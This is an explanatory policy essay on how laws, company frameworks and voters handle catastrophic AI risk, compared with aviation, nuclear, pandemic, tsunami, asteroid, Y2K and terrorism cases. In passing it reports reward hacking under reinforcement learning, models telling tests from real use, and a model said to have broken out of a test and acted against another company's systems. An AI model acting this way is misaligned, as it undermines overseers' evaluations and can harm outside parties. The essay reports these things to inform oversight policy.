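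The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that faithfully follows a weak plan could still receive a clean audit. Akerman, a law firm, compares the law to the rules for selling shares, which make companies disclose risks and leave buyers to judge them. Without an audit, the public has to rely largely on the company's word, and Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify compliance yet. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

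The EU goes further. Under its code, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand access to models, order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

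The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the code. Meta declined to sign when the code came out, arguing that it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can choose another way to show that they do.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

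Aviation regulators start with how many accidents they are willing to tolerate. When they developed modern rules for aircraft systems, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from system failures. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could destroy it. The limit for each failure was therefore:

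1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

Engineers can design to this limit, and a regulator can reject an aircraft that exceeds it. The US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart still use the figure in their guidance.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of accidental death. To apply it, the commission uses two benchmarks: a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of severe core damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radiation. These give engineers and critics a common standard for arguing about whether a reactor is safe enough, though they are not strict legal limits.

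### Capability levels in AI companies' frameworks

AI companies usually base their limits on what a model can do. For example, a company may decide to add stronger filters and better protection against theft before release if tests show that a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. In the international safety report, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for setting such limits in 2025. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models could give novices this help. The companies acted without agreeing on a probability, as many decision rules for deep uncertainty recommend.

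The EU code takes the same approach. Companies must define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They also forecast when their models will reach the next level and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests. They must estimate the probability of each systemic risk, but they can do so in words. One example in the code is a matrix with the entries "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Each company also chooses and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

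As Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability is a source of risk, and a test score is only one input to an estimate of harm. In the hypothetical example of a model misused for a mass-casualty attack, the risk was 1 in 40,000 a year if the safeguards failed independently and 1 in 2,000 if monitoring failed whenever the model failed to refuse. The model's capabilities and safeguards are the same in both cases, so a company could meet its framework either way. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow the first system and block the second, but only if assessors could tell which one they were assessing.

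Without a stated probability, nobody can add up the risks that different companies accept. Suppose that ten companies each consider a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of global catastrophe acceptable and that the risks are independent:

One year: 1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%  
Twenty years: 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

Every company would have stayed within its own limit, but few people would knowingly accept the combined risk. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by first setting an overall limit and then dividing it among the possible failures.

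Neglect is harder to show when a company's risk limit has no number. A company that commits to keeping a risk below 1 in 100,000 has broken its rule if its own model puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. If it commits only to an "acceptable" risk, outsiders may never be able to show that it has given the risk too little weight.

The best argument for capability levels is that they require less guesswork than probability limits. The aviation limit came from accident records, but no such records exist for an AI catastrophe, so a company could reach almost any probability by choosing convenient assumptions. Outsiders can repeat a test of whether a model can find software flaws. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. A dangerous ability could go undetected, and the safeguards that depend on finding it would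 not take effect.

Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the result and regulators compare it with a limit set in advance. They leave policymakers to choose the limit. Even a rough limit could be useful. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10 percent or more for most of the risks they rated. If those estimates were ten times too high, the chance would still be at least 1 percent, far above what regulators accept for an airliner or a reactor.

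### Promises that depend on competitors

A company can abandon a limit it set for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A serious argument for doing so is that a careful company that stops alone while its rivals continue loses influence over the technology and may not delay a catastrophe at all. But competition also makes companies want to release risky models, so a promise that holds only when rivals make it too gives little protection when it is most needed. California's law can make a company explain such a change but cannot stop it.

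An agreement among companies could solve part of this problem. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the accord is not specifically about AI that far exceeds people. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might check, are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

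The accord covers more of the industry than any single company's promise, and its deadlines are close enough that it will soon be possible to check whether companies meet them. But it is voluntary. Also, an auditor of internal controls examines how a company makes decisions, which may reveal little about how dangerous its models are.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

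Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words, so lower is better. Companies can calculate perplexity fairly easily, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. That could make the problem worse, because a model trained this way can learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted, like the agent that put a bucket over its head.

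A shared limit would still address the weakness of pausing alone, and Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But OpenAI's proposal, like the company frameworks, leaves open how low the risk must be before safeguards count as adequate.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

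The bill resembles the pass-or-fail rules that aviation regulators use alongside probabilities. Such a rule is attractive when nobody can agree on the odds, but legislators have to define what it prohibits. A broad definition of the precursor traits could ban useful systems that people already rely on, which is Reason's objection, while a narrow one could let a company build something just as dangerous that lacks the listed traits.

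In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. The ban would target the step that MIRI expects to lead quickly to superintelligence. It would have to define that step carefully, because AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code while people steer much of the work.

### What experts expected to work

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 US experts in AI technology and policy considered, over three rounds, how desirable and how feasible 11 types of legal and policy measure were. The experts were not very optimistic about any of them, and grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most as the study went on.

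The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI among the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. These results give some support to the disclosure laws that California and New York adopted.

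The panel's ratings are weaker evidence that strict rules would fail to reduce the risk. The panel could have rated a measure poorly because it thought Congress would never pass it, even if the measure would work well once in force. The panel was also small, and it gave its answers in January and February 2025, before any of the three state laws passed. Illinois has since made audits mandatory, so at least one of the measures it rated least promising was more feasible than it looked.

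### Whether the law has caught up

Legislators have moved quickly on AI compared with earlier hazards. The Dutch set legal flood standards five years after the 1953 flood, whereas California and the EU adopted rules on loss of control of AI before it had caused any comparable disaster. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026), so companies may follow the state rules nationwide. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the EU's powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

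However, much of this progress could be reversed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls inconsistent and costly. Companies can leave the accord or rewrite their frameworks. Enforcement also depends on staff and funding. When the EU published its code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for enforcement.

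The law now covers catastrophic AI risk, but still neglects it in one respect. Companies must consider the risk, and in the EU they must stop if they find it unacceptable, but they don't have to reveal what probability of disaster they would accept. The EU could change that without a new AI law, because the code already allows companies to express risks as percentages. A revised code could require companies to give a percentage range for the risk of loss of control, the highest percentage they would tolerate, and their reasons for choosing that limit.

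## What past rare disasters show about preparation

Safety frameworks, audits and reporting rules work only if people fund and enforce them before anything has gone badly wrong. Governments and companies have often failed to do this for rare disasters, but they have sometimes succeeded, and have occasionally spent more than the danger seemed to justify.

### How people learn about rare dangers

Whether people give a rare event too much or too little weight depends partly on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) had 100 students choose between gambles. Half read the odds and payoffs. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing. In one case, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance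 of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by clicking.

One reason is that many of the clickers never saw the large loss. They typically sampled about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. The chance of missing a 10 percent event in seven tries is:

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48, or 48 percent

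People who learn about risks from experience tend to give more weight to their most recent results, so they tend to underrate a rare danger until it happens. People who read a description of the danger may overrate it.

In the 1970s the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed about 3,000 homeowners in parts of the United States at risk of floods or earthquakes. Many had no insurance, even where the government subsidised it, and people often bought it only after a disaster. Kunreuther later found that Americans typically keep a flood policy for just two to four years. After a few dry years they see the premiums as wasted money, although the chance of a flood has not changed.

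Elections can give governments little reason to prepare for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 (*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, 2009). The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief after a disaster, but not where it spent more on preparing for one. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage, yet each year the federal government spent roughly $3 billion on relief and only about $200 million on preparation.

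Voters may not have known about the prevention, since people are more likely to remember a relief cheque than to notice a wider drain under a road. The $15 figure comes from ordinary hazards such as storms and floods, so we can't use it to estimate what a dollar of AI safety spending would achieve.

### Risks without a constituency

Flood victims can demand better protection, but leaders may face less pressure to prevent a global catastrophe that has not yet happened. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that global catastrophes attract too little effort partly because nobody in power gains much by preventing them. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a president who ignores it has a 99.6 percent chance of finishing a four-year term before it happens. A country that pays for prevention also shares the benefit with countries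 that paid nothing.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of rare catastrophic risks the "tragedy of the uncommons". *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) lists the three causes he identifies: people have no example in mind, their concern does not grow in step with the number of victims, and the threat of punishment deters too little, since no court would remain after extinction. Wiener wants experts to assess such risks because societies cannot learn about them by trial and error.

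For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. Several thought that governments would act only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior adviser predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously once something had happened, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 11, and that by then it would be too late. Another interviewee said that a health ministry asking for preparedness money has to tell the finance ministry what return to expect, but the two have no shared definition of preparedness.

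Some interviewees blamed a lack of time more than bad incentives. One compared legislators to "single parents with three jobs". Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are. If the main problem is a lack of time, a small permanent team could solve much of it. Such a team would help less if politicians had incentives to ignore its advice.

### The UK's influenza plan

British officials had thought a great deal about pandemics before 2020. In its 2017 risk register, the government warned that pandemic influenza could kill up to 750,000 people. It listed other new infectious diseases separately and expected them to cause several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19, which belonged to this second category, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

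Planners had good reason to worry about influenza, which had caused four pandemics since 1918. But two coronavirus diseases had also caused deadly outbreaks, SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK COVID-19 Inquiry concluded that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable and that leaving one out of the official risk assessments was a fundamental error.

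Health officials knew about many of the weaknesses. In February 2016 they rehearsed a MERS outbreak in England, and participants called for better plans for protective equipment and quarantine. That October, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic, and the organisers concluded that the country could not cope with one. By June 2020, the government had fully dealt with only 8 of the 22 lessons from the exercise.

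The inquiry gave several reasons for the failure to act. The government's influenza strategy dated from 2011 and focused mainly on coping with a pandemic, not stopping its spread, so ministers had no worked-out plan for mass testing or lockdowns. Officials relied too heavily on a single worst-case scenario, the method the register still uses. Scientific advisers did not challenge one another enough, too many bodies shared responsibility, and preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic work.

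Officials greatly underestimated the danger from coronaviruses. They rated influenza as one of the country's gravest risks but failed to act on what their own exercise had found. Adding a coronavirus entry to the risk register would have fixed only the first problem.

Outsiders also misjudged the UK's readiness. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked it second among 195 countries, behind the United States. New Zealand had also planned only for influenza. According to Boyd and Wilson, its decision-makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, which became their most effective measures. Its early success came more from quick decisions than from its pandemic plan.

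### The seawall at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's owner had designed its defences for waves of about 6 metres. The water knocked out the emergency power and cooling. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

In 2002, Japanese government seismologists warned that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. They put the chance at about 20 percent over 30 years for the whole trench, and about 6 percent for any one stretch. In 2008, engineers working for Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Executives heard the result that summer. Instead of building new defences, they asked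 a society of civil engineers to study the method. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on March 7, 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant.

The executives had some grounds for doubt, because the warning conflicted with the engineering society's existing method and no such earthquake was on record for that stretch. But TEPCO admitted in 2012 that it had also feared new safety measures would alarm the public and encourage lawsuits. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators.

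A rough break-even calculation suggests that the doubts did not justify waiting. Suppose that better defences would have cost 50 billion yen and had an even chance of preventing the accident, which the government has estimated to cost more than 20 trillion yen:

50 billion ÷ (0.5 × 20 trillion) = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The seismologists' estimate of 6 percent was twelve times this threshold. Even if the plant had only ten years left to run, the chance would have been about 2 percent, still four times the threshold. The risk would therefore have exceeded the threshold even if TEPCO had given the warning only a modest chance of being right.

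Other operators in the region had better defences. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and met a wave of about 13 metres, but its builders had put it on ground almost 15 metres above the sea. At the Tokai plant, the operator raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after a new local tsunami estimate. The work was not quite finished when a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived, and one pump flooded, but the other two kept running.

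### Rare dangers that people did prepare for

The United States prepared for asteroid impacts even though no large asteroid had struck in recorded history. In 1998 Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Astronomers reached the target a few years late, and the survey cost a few million dollars a year for much of that time. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit.

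Asteroids are unusually easy to plan for. Astronomers can count them, predict their paths decades ahead and estimate how many remain to be found. Each one found to be harmless lowers the remaining risk, and no company loses money from the search. Progress slowed when the search became more expensive. Congress later asked NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and NASA missed that target by a wide margin.

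Before the year 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide on checks and repairs, and little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

The Y2K bug caused some serious faults. A US spy-satellite system lost much of its function for several days, and a British hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Countries that spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures, so some people concluded that the danger had been a myth. The repairs probably prevented many more faults, but nobody can determine how much of the spending was necessary.

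The Year 2000 computer problem was easier to act on because engineers could set a clock forward and see what broke. The deadline was also fixed, and a company that ignored the problem would suffer many of the consequences itself.

Terrorism is the strongest evidence that people can give a rare danger too much weight. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before September 11. At the current US value of $14.2 million per life, and counting only deaths, such spending would have to prevent:

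$75 billion ÷ $14.2 million ≈ 5,300 deaths a year

That is nearly twice as many people each year as were killed on September 11. Ordinary people overreacted too, by driving instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional American road deaths in the year after the attacks.

Supporters of the spending could reply that it also lowers the chance of a nuclear or biological attack far worse than September 11. People make the same kind of argument for AI safety, and both arguments need evidence that the measures would work. Screening airline passengers, for example, does little to stop someone from making a pathogen.

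### The warnings that came to nothing

Governments hold inquiries only after something has gone wrong, so inquiries give a distorted picture of ignored warnings. Investigators search the files and usually find someone who predicted the disaster. Suppose that experts issue 100 warnings, of which 5 prove right, and that acting on each costs $1 billion and acting on a correct one prevents a disaster. Acting on all 100 would then cost $20 billion per disaster prevented, rather than the $1 billion it appears to cost in hindsight.

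| Cost of each disaster | Cost of acting on all 100 warnings | Damage prevented | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | Ignore them all |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion | Act on them all |

In both cases, investigators would hold five inquiries and find each time that officials had ignored a clear warning. Someone who saw only those inquiries could not tell which policy was better.

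Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. In 1976, US officials feared that a new swine flu would cause a pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused a paralysing illness in roughly 1 in 100,000 recipients. A warning can be sound even if the predicted disaster never happens. In February 2025, NASA estimated that a newly found asteroid had a 3.1 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further observations ruled out the impact.

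Knowing the outcome affects how people judge the evidence. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay more than 13 trillion yen for failing to act on the tsunami warning. In 2025 a higher court with largely the same documents reversed the decision because it did not think the executives could have foreseen the disaster clearly enough to be required to shut the plant.

The selection problem weakens the general lesson that people ignore warnings more than it weakens the Fukushima case. TEPCO's decision fails a break-even test in which every figure except the cost of the accident was available beforehand. The operator of the Tokai plant acted on a similar warning, which shows that doing so was practical. The British case also holds up well, because officials had tested their influenza plan and found it inadequate before any pandemic began.

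A successful precaution leaves no disaster to investigate, so good prevention is underrepresented in the historical record and can look like waste. People can also only study disasters that somebody survived, which limits what they can learn from the record about extinction.

### Which existential risks the UN discusses

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring how much attention different risks receive, including those that have never happened. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library for mentions of existential risks. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 concerned nuclear war, and all other risks, including AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes, accounted for 30. They concluded that UN members were giving these threats too little attention.

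The count fits the idea that people attend to dangers they have seen. Nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945, and decades of diplomacy followed. But a count of mentions doesn't measure how much attention each risk deserves, and nuclear war may well have been the largest of these risks for most of the UN's history. Diplomats may also discuss a danger without calling it existential. The count predates the UN's scientific panel on AI, so its figures for AI are now out of date.

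### What national security professionals expect

By 2026 many US security specialists regarded loss of control over AI as a serious possibility. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them between April 30 and July 15. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

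They thought mass death much less likely. About a quarter of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many evidently thought AI could operate outside human control without killing large numbers of people.

The survey also included a question about how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both this question and the one about probability.

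| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Above it | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| Below it | 39% | 22 |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues emphasise that 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit. The 45 percent who put it clearly above are stronger evidence of neglect, because they think the country is exceeding a limit they would set themselves. However, they make up fewer than a quarter of all respondents, and their limits are personal opinions that no agency has adopted.

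The sample may also lean towards people concerned about AI. The researchers recruited through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 111 of the 350 people they invited completed the survey. They acknowledge that this may favour people who already consider AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

The answers about institutions may be more useful, because these respondents know how government works. Fifty-nine percent chose the speed of response as one of the largest gaps in defending against AI threats, and 48 percent chose laws and regulations. In written comments, respondents described a government with no agreed process for deciding what to do about a sign of lost control. One wrote of colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Thirty-nine percent were confident that there would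 be reliable warning signs before human-level AI arrived, and the same share were sceptical.

This resembles the UK after Exercise Cygnus, when people inside the system knew it was not ready and the government fixed little. It differs from the UK's treatment of coronaviruses because here the specialists had not dismissed the danger.

Officials and AI workers reacted quickly to a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. On July 21, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and acted against another company's systems. Members of a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and several state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. TEPCO, by contrast, did not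 share its calculation outside the company for almost three years.

### The surge of attention in autumn 2026

Public attention rose sharply in September. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how the news spread after a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in protest, and a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that debate over such scenarios intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development.

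Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most people wanted to slow AI down without stopping it.

Much of this concern predated the September news. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 poll in which 53 percent of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The news may have done more to make people willing to talk about the danger than to change their minds about it.

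Concern also does not easily become political pressure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. In that poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25 percent of all voters thought so and still did not rank AI among their two most important issues. That leaves about 2 percent who did both:

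2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7 percent

About 7 percent of voters who expected AI to cause human extinction ranked it as a top issue, compared with 6 percent of all voters. Rounding makes the first figure imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters ranked AI as a top issue. Some may have thought the danger was distant, or doubted that politicians could do anything about it.

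The September news may have changed this, but *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran still led voters' priorities. If voters reward preparation for AI risks as little as they reward preparation for floods, politicians who adopt safety standards will gain few votes, even though the standards have wide support.

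Concern is also becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this has risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45 percent. One official Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought that individuals could rarely make a difference once political positions had hardened.

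Sceptics think concern about AI more closely resembles the reaction to terrorism. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, argues that sensational coverage has inflated the danger, while US intelligence agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats. The security survey partly supports this view. Misuse by adversaries was the most commonly named leading threat, chosen by 72 percent of respondents, while 39 percent chose people gradually handing control to AI. But these respondents work on such threats for a living, and their high estimates of loss of control are hard to attribute to headlines that appeared months after the survey.

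### Which pattern AI fits

The five past cases differ in ways that bear on AI.

| Danger | Were the odds known? | What prompted or delayed action | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Fairly well | Low cost and a measurable target | Strong |
| Year-2000 faults | No, but the date was | Fixed deadline and testable faults | Strong |
| Terrorism after 2001 | Poorly | A vivid attack | Heavy, perhaps excessive |
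| Coronavirus pandemic in the UK | Poorly | Plans built around influenza | Weak |
| Tsunami at Fukushima | Roughly | Cost and fear of public alarm | Weak |

The United States spent heavily on counterterrorism although the odds of an attack were uncertain, while TEPCO didn't build a seawall even though it had a usable tsunami estimate. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that governments and companies neglect AI risk only because nobody can measure it.

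AI risk has few of the features that helped people prepare for asteroids and the year-2000 bug. It has no fixed deadline, and engineers cannot test for a catastrophe by setting a clock forward, as they could for year-2000 failures. Precautions would cost money for some of the world's richest companies, which also hold much of the evidence about the risk, as TEPCO did before the Fukushima accident.

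The two-button experiment suggests why people may overrate and underrate the danger at the same time. They read vivid descriptions of extinction, but they also use AI every day without serious trouble. In the October 2025 poll, 85 percent of chatbot users found the programs at least somewhat helpful. Officials and managers who use AI at work are having the same reassuring experience, but it is very little evidence about rare failures.

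For now, AI fits the pattern of flood insurance better than that of terrorism. Incidents and warnings have raised concern, and governments have passed some laws, but there has been no catastrophe to keep attention high. Homeowners let their insurance lapse after a few years without a flood, and governments could do the same with AI safety budgets. Nathan and Hyams report that policies tend to survive once they have their own staff, money and routines. A government that wanted its response to last after public attention faded could therefore give a permanent body a budget for several years, and require it to publish which lessons from each incident or exercise remain unaddressed.
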